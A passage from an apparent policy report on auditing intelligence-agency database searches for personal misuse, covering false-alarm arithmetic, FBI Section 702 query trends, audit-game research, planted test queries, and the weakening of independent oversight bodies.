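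Sampling is much more likely to catch repeated misuse, such as the 37 mislabelled searches described earlier, than a single improper search. A model that reads all of an employee's personal searches may be no more likely to catch the misuse than if it read only one, because if it accepts a false reason once, it could accept that reason every time.

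## False alarms, their arithmetic and their costs

If a language model flags 2 percent of 300,000 searches, people have to review 6,000. Nearly all of these will be proper, because personal misuse is so rare that even a small error rate on proper searches produces far more alarms than misuse does. Each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and may put an innocent employee under suspicion. Fear of being flagged may also discourage staff from making searches they should make.

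### How rare misuse produces false alarms

The precision of an audit is the share of flagged searches that are improper. It depends on three numbers. The detection rate *d* is the share of improper searches that the audit flags, and the false positive rate *f* is the share of proper searches that it flags. The base rate *b* is the share of all searches that are improper.

Out of *N* searches, *Nb* are improper, so the audit raises *dNb* true alarms. The other *N*(1 − *b*) searches are proper, and the audit raises *fN*(1 − *b*) false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

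precision = *db* ÷ (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose an invented agency runs 1,000,000 queries a year, of which 20 are improper. The base rate is then 0.00002. The audit detects 90 percent of the improper queries, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes for each alarm:

| | *f* = 1% | *f* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 100 |
| Precision | 0.18% | 15% |
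| Review time | 5,009 hours | 59 hours |
| Review time per improper query found | 278 hours | 3.3 hours |

The first audit would occupy about three people all year. They would clear more than 500 legitimate searches for every improper one, and might well clear the improper one by mistake.

Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would add only two true alarms, so the agency should work on the false positive rate first. That rate would have to fall to about 0.0018 percent, or one false alarm in 55,000 proper queries, for half of the alarms to be real. The language models tested on simulated office logs wrongly flagged at least 1.9 percent of normal entries, about a thousand times that rate.

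A false positive rate that is low per query can be very high per employee. If 2,000 employees each ran 500 of the million queries in a year, and false alarms were random, then at a 1 percent rate an honest employee would have a 0.7 percent chance (0.99^500) of going the whole year without one. Practically everyone would come under review. At a 0.01 percent rate, about one employee in 20 would be reviewed. In reality, the alarms would be concentrated among people with unusual work, such as translators who search on behalf of many different teams.

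### What a second check gains and loses

The agency could pass each alarm to a second check before a person reads it. For example, a statistical detector might flag an unusual search, and other software might then look for the number in the case file. Suppose this second check flags 80 percent of improper searches and 2 percent of proper ones. The table starts from the first audit with its 1 percent false positive rate:

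| Rule for sending a search to a reviewer | Improper searches found, on average | False alarms | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check flags it | 18 | 10,000 | 0.18% | 5,009 hours |
| Both checks flag it, independent errors | 14.4 | 200 | 6.7% | 107 hours |
| Both checks flag it, overlapping errors | 14.4 | 3,000 | 0.48% | 1,507 hours |
| Either check flags it | 19.6 | 29,800 | 0.07% | 14,900 hours |

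Requiring both checks cuts review time by 98 percent but misses about one in five of the improper searches the first check found. This trade-off is worthwhile if reviewers could never have read all 10,000 alarms.

The saving depends on the two checks making different mistakes. The third row assumes that the second check wrongly confirms 30 percent of the first one's false alarms. This could happen with searches based on unrecorded tips, which the detector flags as unusual and which have no explanation in the case file.

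If reviewers examine every search that either check flags, they find nearly all misuse, but their work triples. That rule makes sense only for a small group of searches, such as those about politicians and journalists.

### The polygraph comparison

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same arithmetic to lie detector tests for government employees. The council, which advises the US government on science, imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a more accurate test than the research supported:

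| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

On the sensitive setting, the government would have to investigate 200 loyal employees for every spy it found. On the strict setting, the test would classify over 99.5 percent of people correctly, yet eight spies would pass. The council concluded that the test was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees.

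Spies in this example are 50 times as common as improper queries in the invented agency, so the agency's problem is harder. The agency example also optimistically assumed that detection would stay at 90 percent while the false positive rate fell a hundredfold. That would take a better detector. Raising the alarm threshold of an existing one reduces false alarms but misses more true cases, as the polygraph misses six of the eight spies it would otherwise catch.

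Query audits have an advantage over polygraph screening, because an auditor can often follow up a flagged query with a better test, such as checking the target's call records. Doctors can likewise use an imperfect screening test because they often have a more accurate one for patients who test positive. The council found no such second test for the polygraph, and advised agencies that still used it to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate.

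The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs might deter misconduct and prompt confessions, as they did at the NSA. Those benefits come from people's belief in the test, so even an inaccurate test can produce them. An agency could likewise deter some misuse with a poor detector, as long as its managers did not trust it so much that they neglected other safeguards.

### What an alarm costs the employee

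The FBI's experience gives some idea of what staff would face, although its process deals with searches that reviewers have already found noncompliant. The government fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) states that employees involved in any such incident immediately lose access to the raw surveillance data pending review. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General describes a more lenient practice, in which suspension is optional and officials sometimes waive it when they expect to find no negligence, such as after a typing error. The FBI may have become stricter since, or the fact sheet may leave out the exceptions.

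Several witnesses told the Inspector General that the process was too slow and sometimes left employees "in limbo for several months". Part of the delay came from a backlog, because the FBI applied its 2023 disciplinary procedure to searches that predated it. Officials expected later cases to move faster. Since the FBI found negligence in only six of more than 800 matters, most of the people who waited had made at most a small mistake.

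An alarm about personal misuse would probably be harder on the employee than one about a missing approval, because it suggests that he spied on someone and may lead to questions about his marriage. If colleagues learn that he is under review, they may not fully trust him again, even if he is cleared. The National Research Council warned that false positives, or merely the fear of them, could cause security agencies to lose skilled people.

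An agency can reduce this harm by checking the case file before contacting the employee, and by asking him about the source of a phone number as a matter of routine. It should suspend his access at this stage only if it has strong evidence or fears that he will search again.

### The fall in FBI searches

The FBI's U.S. person queries fell by 99.8 percent between 2021 and 2024. The table combines the counts in the Inspector General's review with the latest one from ODNI (2026), and lists some of the changes made in each period:

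| Year to November | U.S. person queries | Changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Internal audit office created |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default, lawyers' approval for large batches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | New compulsory training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Disciplinary procedure, written reasons required before the search |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval and later review of every U.S. person query |
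| 2025 | 7,413 | Participants filter switched off and replaced |

Measuring from the 2021 peak exaggerates the fall, because most of that year's increase came from large batches of searches in a single investigation into foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. But the 2024 total is still more than 99 percent below the 2020 total.

The change of default probably explains much of the first drop. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff, U.S. person queries fell 93 percent between the first and second halves of 2021, from 3,171,012 to 223,041. (These numbers add up to more than the annual total, presumably because they include repeated terms.) The FISA Court thought the new default was the only apparent explanation for the decline. However, the hacking investigation had inflated the first-half count, so the 93 percent overstates the effect of the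 new default.

Queries fell by another 90 percent between 2023 and 2024, long after the default changed, so that change cannot easily explain the drop. Witnesses gave the Inspector General three main reasons. The first was the burden of writing a justification, filling in a long form and getting a lawyer's approval. The second was "audit fatigue" from answering questions from two sets of reviewers about the same search. The third was fear of discipline, and several witnesses had heard colleagues call the consequences "FISA jail".

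Many searches also find nothing, so an employee may decide that the paperwork isn't worth doing. The government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* reports that only between 28 and 38 percent of U.S. person queries in 2024 and 2025 returned any Section 702 material. ODNI points out that an empty result can still be useful, for instance by showing that a traveller merely shares a name with a terrorist.

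The evidence that employees are afraid to search is second-hand. None of the employees whom the Inspector General interviewed said they were reluctant themselves, but they and other witnesses had heard of such reluctance from colleagues. Some users also said that answering auditors' questions was not much of a burden. However, employees might hesitate to tell an inspector that they avoid part of their job.

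The Inspector General reported in October 2025 that nobody had systematically analysed why searches had fallen, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff reported in April 2026 that the Justice Department and the FBI still had not done so. An analysis seems feasible, since the FBI already compiles its query counts every quarter for the FISA Court. Quarterly figures for each field office could show whether searches fell after the disciplinary procedure began in June 2023 or only after the approval rule of April 2024.

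The rise to 7,413 is also unexplained. The FBI reported it to Congress in a letter of 11 March 2026 that gave no reason, and a spokesperson declined to comment to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. ODNI attributes the still-low number to technical and policy controls and to "individual caution".

Batch queries might account for the whole increase in 2025, since they rose by more than the total did. If one term in a batch of 50 identifies an American, the FBI counts all 50 as U.S. person queries. The number of separate decisions to search for an American may therefore have kept falling. However, the two counts treat repeated terms differently, so subtracting batch queries from the total gives only a rough estimate.

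### Whether fewer searches are a loss or a gain

Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses feared that staff were not running searches they should and that the bureau could miss a serious threat. Deputy Director Abbate urged the workforce in 2024 to keep looking for threats in the data while following the rules. Almost every witness wanted a practice system where staff could learn to write queries without risking a reportable violation. The FBI's main search system cannot support one, and the bureau has no precise date for replacing it.

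Critics of the programme welcome the decline in searches. In Just Security, an online journal on national security law, the Brennan Center describes the argument that searching for Americans' messages without a warrant is unconstitutional. On that view, each search that agents no longer run is one fewer intrusion. The FISA Court considers the programme lawful, but it too wrote in April 2024 that the decline alone showed the FBI's searches had become "less intrusive" for Americans.

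Both sides could be right about different searches. Many of those that disappeared in 2021 were accidental, so the FBI lost little when they stopped. The later decline is more worrying because each search now takes deliberate effort, and an employee who gives up may have had a good reason to search. To check whether useful searches are being missed, reviewers could take a random sample of recent cases and count the searches that the known facts would have justified but nobody ran.

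The count is also an imperfect measure of privacy. The Justice Department told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff of anecdotal evidence that some employees read through Section 702 data by hand instead of running queries. This may expose the messages of many more people than a narrow search would, and it leaves no entry in the query log. The total for 2024 also omits the unlogged searches made with the participants filter.

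Cutting unnecessary searches makes misuse easier to find. If the invented agency ran 100,000 queries instead of a million, with the same 20 improper ones, the audit with a 1 percent false positive rate would raise 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Its precision would rise from 0.18 to 1.8 percent with the same software.

### Thresholds and random samples

If an agency can't review every alarm, the simplest method is to rank searches by score and read as many as time allows. The number of improper searches among the last few hundred alarms matters, and the average over all alarms doesn't show it. Suppose a strict threshold produces 100 alarms, 10 of them real, and a looser one produces 10,018, of which 18 are real. The looser threshold adds 9,918 alarms to find eight more improper searches. At 30 minutes per alarm, each of those eight takes about 620 hours to find, compared with five hours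 for each of the first ten.

Whether this is worth the auditors' time depends on how much harm a search could do. An agency might accept it for searches by someone whose former partner has accused them of stalking. For most staff, auditors would probably do more good by spending the same hours checking justifications against case files.

A fixed threshold also lets employees avoid being flagged by staying just below it. If they learn that software flags anyone who looks up the same number ten times in a month, a man can look up his ex-wife's number nine times. If auditors review some unflagged searches at random, he can't be sure he will go unnoticed.

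Random samples can measure common faults but are likely to miss rare ones. In the invented agency, two of the roughly 990,000 searches that the audit does not flag are improper. A random sample of 2,000 of those searches would have a 0.4 percent chance of including either one. Even if reviewers recognised every improper search and found none in the sample, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1,500 remained. But the same sample would give a decent estimate of a labelling error that affects one search in 100.

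The FBI could free up auditors' time by sampling. The Inspector General suggested that the FBI's internal auditors read only a sample of U.S. person queries, or concentrate on issues the National Security Division does not cover, to avoid duplicating the division's full review. At half an hour per query, reading a quarter of the 9,089 queries instead of all of them would save about 3,400 hours. That is enough time to review some 6,800 searches labelled as foreign, a large addition to the roughly 11,200 that the division examined in a year.

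### Audit games

Research on audit games treats the choice of what to review as a contest with an employee who knows the policy and looks for gaps in it. In *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), the employer decides how likely it is to inspect each record access and how severely to punish a violation. The employee then chooses whichever violation benefits him most. In this model, a harsher penalty harms the employer even if nobody breaks the rules, because it creates a fearful workplace.

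Audits deter a calculating employee from cheating when *pΔ* ≥ *D*, where *p* is the chance of an audit, *Δ* the penalty and *D* the benefit of cheating. If a man values reading his ex-wife's messages at 1 and keeping his job at 50, a 2 percent chance of an audit is enough to deter him. If auditors recognise only one personal search in five, the agency has to audit 10 percent of searches.

This suggests a cheap but harsh policy of rare audits and enormous penalties. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows mathematically that an organisation drifts towards this policy if it bears none of the harm from false accusations. The agency in the example could halve its audits by doubling the penalty, but an employee it wrongly found guilty would suffer twice as much. The agency should therefore treat harm to innocent staff as harm to itself. The paper also notes that if audits are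 hidden, people respond to their own estimate of the chance of being audited, which may be too low.

Reviewers also have to choose between different types of alarm. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a hospital in Nashville where staff open records about 1.8 million times each workday and trigger more than 30,000 alerts. If each alert took 30 minutes to review, one day's alerts would occupy nearly 1,900 reviewers for eight hours.

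If the reviewers always start with the same type of alert, a snooper can choose another. Suppose a smaller hospital has 300 alerts a day about colleagues' records and 200 about neighbours' records, and can review 100 in total:

| Policy | Chance of review, colleague's record | Chance of review, neighbour's record |
|---|---|---|
| Always colleagues first | 33% | 0% |
| Always neighbours first | 0% | 50% |
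| Colleagues first on a random 60% of days, neighbours first on the rest | 20% | 20% |

Under the third policy, neither type of alert is safe for a snooper to trigger. Yan and colleagues use a more general version, which picks the order of alert types at random and caps the time spent on each. This version beat simpler rules in tests on six weeks of the hospital's logs. They measured success by how little a calculating snooper could expect to gain, so the tests do not show how many real snoopers the hospital would catch.

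Warnings can deter more snooping with the same number of audits. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a system that sometimes responds to a suspicious request by telling the user that the hospital may investigate it and asking whether to proceed. Reviewers later audit some of these requests. Suppose they can audit 10 percent of them, and a snooper gives up only if the chance of an audit exceeds 15 percent. Without warnings, nobody gives up. If the system warns a random half of the users and reviewers audit only requests from that half, warned users face a 20 percent chance of an audit, so half of the snoopers give up.

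But honest users see the warnings too, and some may abandon a search they need to make. Yan and colleagues include this harm in their calculation, and their method still did better than methods without warnings on 10 million real accesses with about 26,000 alerts. The harm could be much greater in an agency whose staff may already be avoiding proper searches than in a hospital, where a doctor with a patient waiting will usually click past the warning.

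These models fit intelligence work only partly. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) notes that basic audit games assume the attacker knows every item competing for the auditor's attention, whereas nobody can predict the day's false alarms. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to inspect some items, which would suit an agency where few people may open a given case file. But insiders may act more from jealousy than calculation. The NSA employee who tasked a number from her husband's phone later reported herself, which is hard to explain if she had weighed the odds.

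Most of the models also assume that an audit reveals the truth. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists "noisy or partial verification" among the problems its method leaves open. This is a central difficulty in detecting personal misuse, because a reviewer may examine an improper search and still accept an invented tip as the reason for it.

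## Who checks the auditing model and the people who run it

When a reviewer accepts an invented tip, the records don't show the mistake. An agency therefore can't tell from its normal results how much misuse its audit misses, and has to test the audit to find out. It also has to monitor the people who run the software, because they can suppress an alert as easily as investigate it. When the agency's leaders want the improper searches, the audit helps only if someone they don't control can see its findings.

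### Planting improper queries

A seeded test query is an improper query that testers plant to see whether the audit catches it. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, with software that adds the image of a gun to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener notices.

To test whether the audit catches personal misuse, an overseer from outside the audit team could invent an ex-wife for a volunteer. The overseer adds her phone number to his personnel file, puts a few made-up messages in the database, and asks him to search for the number and give a false reason for the search. He should use his normal account, because a new one would look suspicious whatever he searched for. Before the search, the overseer gives a third office a sealed note describing the test, so that the volunteer can prove he was following instructions.

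If an audit detects a share *p* of a given kind of query, its chance of catching all of *n* planted ones is *p*^*n*. At a detection rate of 95 percent, the chance of catching all 59 of 59 planted queries is 0.95^59, or 4.8 percent, and at any lower rate it is smaller. An agency whose audit catches all 59 can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the detection rate for this kind of query is above 95 percent.

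If the audit misses some, the agency needs more tests to support the same conclusion:

| Detection rate to demonstrate | Tests needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

The agency has to choose the number of tests in advance. If it keeps adding tests until the result looks good enough, it will overstate the detection rate.

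Catching 59 American phone numbers labelled as foreign doesn't show how well the audit detects invented tips. Testing 59 copies of the same false reason is also not much better than testing one, because a model that recognises the first will probably recognise them all. Testers could get more variety from the NSA's known cases, such as an employee who searched a foreign girlfriend's number many times or one who searched six email addresses on their first day.

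The test should include the human reviewers. Suppose the model flags 57 of 60 planted queries, but the reviewers accept the stated reasons for 27 of those and clear the employees who ran them. The supplier could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 95 percent, even though the audit as a whole caught only half of the planted queries.

Planted queries also end up in the official statistics unless someone removes them. The FBI's system tests, for example, ended up in its count of mislabelled terms. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department appears to have published results from any test using planted personal searches.

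### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

As described earlier, the overlap between two reviewers' findings can show roughly how many violations both missed. If one reviewer finds 60 violations and another finds 50, with 40 in common, the estimated total is 75:

60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75

Together they found 70, so both missed about five.

The calculation fails if one reviewer influences the other. Suppose the second reviewer reads the first one's notes and adds his other 20 violations to her list. She now has 70, including all 60 of his, and the formula gives 60 × 70 ÷ 60 = 70. It looks as if they found every violation, but they still missed the same five.

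The two reviews of the FBI's queries have this problem. The Justice Department's lawyers told the department's Office of the Inspector General that their review was independent, and they do make their own decision on each query. But they get approval forms and supporting records from the FBI's auditors and read the auditors' worksheet before questioning an employee. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff, the department also does its analysis in a tracker that it shares with the FBI. The auditors also study the department's past findings to learn how to apply the rules.

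The two offices could review some of the same queries without sharing their verdicts until both had finished. Only about 1.4 percent of the FBI's U.S. person queries broke any rule, so a sample of 300 would contain about four violations, too few to be of much use. A full year of separate verdicts might give a reasonable estimate for typing errors and missing approvals.

Even with complete separation, the formula would undercount personal misuse, because some lies are harder to spot than others. Suppose there are 100 improper searches, and each reviewer independently catches 90 percent of the 50 clumsy ones but only 10 percent of the 50 with convincing false reasons. On average, each finds 50, with 41 in common, so the formula gives a total of 61 instead of 100. Planted queries are a better test because the testers know how many convincing lies they planted.

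### Who can change a threshold or close an alert

An audit that passes every test in January may be useless by March if somebody changes its settings. Suppose the software raises an alert for any score of 80 or more, and an employee's search for his ex-wife scores 88. A friendly administrator could protect him in several ways:

| Change | Effect | How another office could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 95 for his unit | The search no longer raises an alert | A record of every change of settings, copied outside the team |
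| List him as a test account | The software ignores all his searches | A regular check of every exemption |
| Close the alert as a duplicate | Nobody investigates it | A second review of a random sample of closed alerts |
| Disconnect one database from the software | Its searches get no score | A comparison of searches run with searches scored |
| Install a weaker version of the model | The search scores 60 | Planted queries that used to raise alerts and no longer do |

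An agency often has good reasons to change a setting. If its auditors face 10,000 false alarms, it has to raise the threshold or exempt some routine work. It should allow such changes but require a written reason and a second person's approval. The NSA's director announced a similar two-person rule for system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, who had worked as one, leaked the agency's documents.

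Another safeguard is for an outside office to repeat the audit. The office keeps a copy of the approved model and its settings, runs last month's queries through it and compares the alerts with those the agency investigated. If the copy flags a search for an employee's ex-wife's number and the agency has no record of an alert, somebody has to explain why. A language model may answer differently each time, so the office should ask about a single mismatch without assuming misconduct, and look for repeated mismatches that favour the same employee or unit.

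An administrator who can recognise the planted test queries could let through the alerts they trigger and suppress real ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected test conditions and reduced pollution only then. The people who run the audit should therefore not know which queries are tests.

### Contractors and the auditors' own data

The FBI depends on a contractor for much of its auditing, including the Navigator dashboard and the Query Assistant. During the Inspector General's review, the unit that audits national security searches had three FBI employees and three contract auditors.

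A contractor can supply skills that an agency has trouble hiring, but the agency may then be unable to check or repair its own tools. If the contractor's staff leave, the remaining auditors might not know why the software scores one query as riskier than another. The agency could avoid this by requiring the contractor to hand over the source code, the test queries and a record of how it chose the thresholds. It should also have someone else run the planted queries, since the contractor has a commercial interest in good results.

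The audit also creates a new collection of sensitive data. To check an employee's reasons for a search, the software may need his case files, his past searches and the phone numbers of his relatives. A dishonest auditor could use these records to find out about a colleague's divorce or which politicians the agency has investigated. At ByteDance, an audit team misused its access by searching journalists' data to find their sources.

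An auditing team is usually small, so another office could read the full log of the team's searches instead of a sample. The software could also delete its copies of case files once a review ends, keeping only the result, the reasons for it and the record numbers it used. An agency that keeps every copy in case it becomes useful creates a second bulk dataset, this one about its own staff.

### Searches that leaders order

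A corrupt administrator has to hide his actions from his superiors. Leaders who order improper searches don't have this problem, because they appoint the auditors, set the audit budget and decide what happens to an alert. The searches they order also pass most automatic checks, because the assignment and the approval are in order.

The choice of subjects may still reveal misuse. Suppose an agency searches its data for 60 members of a legislature split evenly between two parties, and 48 of them belong to the opposition. If each member were chosen independently and without regard to party, the chance of picking 48 or more from the opposition would be about two in a million.

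But the 48 searches may not be separate decisions. If foreign hackers attacked the opposition's email accounts, one legitimate investigation could account for 40 of them. An auditor should therefore count investigations as well as searches and read the files behind the largest ones. Even a strong result would justify only an inquiry, and the leaders could refuse to hold one.

Somebody outside their control therefore has to be able to see the evidence. At the FBI, most reviewers don't meet this condition. The National Security Division is independent of the FBI, but both belong to the Justice Department and answer to the Attorney General. The FISA Court is independent of the department, but it learns about most violations from the division.

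### The FBI's audit office loses rank

In 2020 Attorney General William Barr authorised the FBI to create an audit office led by an assistant director, a senior official. In March 2025 the staff learned that the office would become part of the Inspection Division and that the FBI would abolish the assistant director's post. The assistant director resigned the next month, and an acting section chief took over, according to the Inspector General.

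The office was already short of staff. The unit that audits national security searches had more than a dozen vacant posts. Its leaders had sent several candidates for background checks when the new administration froze civilian hiring in January 2025. The unit had started ten audits since its creation and finished five.

The office's staff said its mission had not changed. The FBI said the reorganisation still needed the department's approval. The Inspector General thought it was too early to tell whether the move had made the office less effective. In April 2026, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff reported that the office still had the same function and the same team of seven auditors.

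These replies suggest that routine checks of forms and search terms continued. They are less reassuring about improper searches ordered by senior officials. An auditor who finds one now has to raise it through the head of another division, and a section chief has less standing than an assistant director to insist on an answer.

The Justice Department's lawyers have no independent access to the FBI's search systems and work from logs that the bureau sends them each week. The Inspector General lists the FBI's own auditors, lawyers and senior managers as users of the Navigator dashboard, but not the Justice Department's lawyers. The department's lawyers can ask for more records and watch employees at work, which is how they discovered the participants filter. But if FBI leaders left entries out of the weekly log, these lawyers would have no database of their own to check it against.

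### Requests to search for politicians and journalists

The 2024 law requires the FBI's Deputy Director to approve the most sensitive searches and excludes political appointees from the decision, in order to keep politics out of it. In a letter to fellow members of Congress, Wyden (2026) argued that this safeguard depends too much on who holds the post. He considered both Dan Bongino, who became Deputy Director in March 2025, and his successor, Andrew Bailey, too partisan to be trusted with these approvals.

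There is little evidence of how Bongino used the power. A witness told the Inspector General that Bongino, in his first weeks, seemed to review requests much as his predecessor, Paul Abbate, had. Bongino declined a voluntary interview, and the Inspector General decided it didn't need to compel him to testify. The Justice Department found no sensitive query that failed the query standard in the year after the law took effect, but Bongino was in office for only about a month of that year.

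Wyden called the later rise in these searches, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, "a blaring alarm". The rise could also have an innocent cause, such as a large investigation into foreign hackers. The totals aren't enough to tell, because they don't show whom the FBI searched for or how many investigations were involved.

A record of rejected requests would help auditors detect biased approvals. Suppose a Deputy Director who belongs to the governing party approves 20 searches for opposition politicians and five for members of his own party. The approvals alone might mean only that agents had more reasons to investigate the opposition. If the record also showed that he had received 20 requests about each party and rejected 15 of those about his own, the difference would be hard to explain.

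The FBI also defended its refusal to keep such a record by arguing that only approved requests lead to searches. The Inspector General disagreed and said that a spreadsheet in the Deputy Director's office would be enough. One witness remembered Abbate rejecting only "two or three" requests. With so few rejections, the record would be easy to keep, but statistics would be of limited use and an auditor would have to read each case.

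### Removals from the oversight bodies

In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one member, Republican Beth Williams. Just Security reported that the board could not start new projects without a quorum.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a federal judge ruled in their favour in May 2025, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, kept them out of office while the government appealed. It reasoned that wrongly shielding officials from the president's supervision would harm the public interest, and it did not accept the lack of a quorum as reason enough to restore them.

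The government's main argument was that the law does not clearly protect board members from dismissal (MLex, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025). The appeals court then postponed the case until the Supreme Court had decided whether the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). EPIC, which had argued for the commissioner's reinstatement, called the Supreme Court's ruling "shameful" and said it exposed watchdogs to political pressure. The ruling probably makes it harder for LeBlanc and Felten to return.

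The board's staff was still able to publish a detailed report on Section 702 in April 2026 because the full board had approved the project in December 2024, before the dismissals, and its rules allowed publication without a vote. The staff also gave Congress a classified version. But the board would need a quorum to open an investigation if a whistleblower described political searches to it today.

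President Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and specific reasons that the law requires. The White House cited changing priorities, and government lawyers argued that the Constitution allows the president to remove such officials. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

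The Justice Department's inspector general was not among those dismissed, and the office published its review of the FBI's searches nine months later. The review criticises the FBI on several points, so the dismissals did not end all internal oversight. But an inspector general who investigated searches ordered by the White House would now know that the president could easily remove him.

### The court opinion that remains secret

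The FISA Court's March 2026 opinion on filtering tools could show outsiders which searches are still not logged, but the government has not released it. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked for it by 15 May, according to *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*, from Senator Wyden's office. The legal deadline passed on 13 September.

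Starks (2026) reports in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* that Attorney General Todd Blanche had promised lawmakers the government would meet that deadline. The Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not immediately answer Starks's questions about the delay in October. A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the committee's leading Democrat, said Warner expected the new Director, Jay Clayton, to release the opinion. EPIC sued in November after the Director's office failed to respond to its formal request for the opinion.

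Wyden has also warned about a secret legal interpretation related to Section 702 that several administrations have relied on. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that this interpretation is separate from the March opinion. Secret interpretations are a particular problem for auditing because an audit compares searches with the rules. If the government reads a rule more broadly than its published text suggests, an honest auditor could report full compliance without the public knowing which interpretation the searches complied with.

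### Copying alerts to an outside body

Agency leaders would find it harder to suppress an alert if the software simultaneously sent a copy to an outside institution. That institution would keep its own list of alerts and ask after, say, 60 days how the agency had resolved each one. Nobody at the agency should be able to delete or edit the copies.

The outside body could read every alert about the FBI's U.S. person queries. If a model flagged 2 percent of 9,089 queries, the body would receive about 180 alerts a year. Searches labelled as foreign are far more numerous, so for those it might keep a fingerprint of every alert and examine a random sample.

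Choosing who should receive the copies is harder. The president can dismiss inspectors general, and the privacy board has no quorum. The FISA Court and the congressional intelligence committees are better protected, but the court has few investigators and the committees are political. The executive branch would probably also object to sending Congress details of active investigations. It already has to send some, because the 2024 law requires the FBI, when it searches for a member of Congress, to promptly notify that member and congressional leaders.

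Copies of alerts would not reveal a directed search that never triggered one. The outside body should therefore also receive a list of all searches for politicians, journalists and religious figures, together with the rejected requests. It could then look for patterns itself, even if the agency's software flagged none of the searches.

### European overseers with direct access

Norway's parliament-appointed EOS Committee and the Dutch review committee CTIVD can look in the intelligence services' own computer systems, so they don't have to wait for the services to send them records. Both employ technical specialists. A Dutch law in force since July 2024 also lets the CTIVD order the services to stop certain operations, whereas many overseers can only recommend stopping them.

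With this access, an overseer can decide for itself what to check instead of reading 200 log entries that the agency has selected. The overseer's staff could write a program that lists every number an analyst searched for more than ten times without producing a report. They could run it on searches for foreigners, which American reviewers rarely read, and compare the total number of searches with the database's own count. An agency could not defeat such a check by changing a threshold in its internal software.

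Direct access to an intelligence service's systems is not always enough to alert an overseer to a possible problem. Denmark's intelligence oversight board also has such access, but it began an inquiry into the foreign intelligence service after receiving material from whistleblowers. In August 2020 the board accused the service of withholding crucial information and giving it false information. A commission that later examined the affair found no grounds for criticising the service.

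An overseer may not know that a particular database exists, or may lack the staff to understand it. Direct access also makes the overseer's employees insiders who could misuse the data, so somebody has to log and review their searches too. There seem to be no published figures on how many personal searches the European bodies have found with their own tools. The main argument for direct access is independence, since an overseer that has it can still look for evidence after an agency stops cooperating.

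The FBI could take a modest step in this direction by giving the Justice Department's lawyers read-only access to the Navigator and the search system. This would help them check whether the weekly logs were complete, but it would do little about misuse ordered by the Attorney General, to whom those lawyers report.

### Telling people that someone searched for them

The person searched for often knows things no auditor does. A journalist, for example, might notice that a search took place the day after she published a leak. Estonians can use a government website to see which public bodies have looked up their data in several state registers. But Wyden points out that the government does not tell Americans when it searches for them in Section 702 data, so they cannot challenge the searches in court.

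An intelligence agency can't notify everyone immediately, because a spy would learn that he was under investigation. After certain kinds of surveillance end, German law requires the authorities to inform the person concerned once this no longer endangers the purpose of the surveillance. A commission can agree to postpone the notice or, after several years, to withhold it permanently.

In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a remedy for bulk interception can be effective without notifying the people affected, if anyone who suspects surveillance can complain to an independent body. This protects the agency's secrets, but it doesn't help people who have no reason to suspect a search, such as a woman who doesn't know that her former husband searched for her.

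A narrower rule would require the agency to notify the victim only after an audit had confirmed personal misuse. In that case the agency has no legitimate investigation of her to protect, and she may need the information for her safety. But if the notice revealed that the search had returned her messages, she might work out that someone she writes to is a surveillance target. The agency could tell her that an employee had improperly searched for her without saying whether he had found anything.

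Confirmed cases are those the audit has already caught, so this rule would help victims more than auditors. To find new cases, an agency would have to send delayed notices about searches it considered proper. It could start with a random sample of old searches in closed cases and see how many of the people notified recognised the employee who ran the search.

### Proofs about records that stay secret

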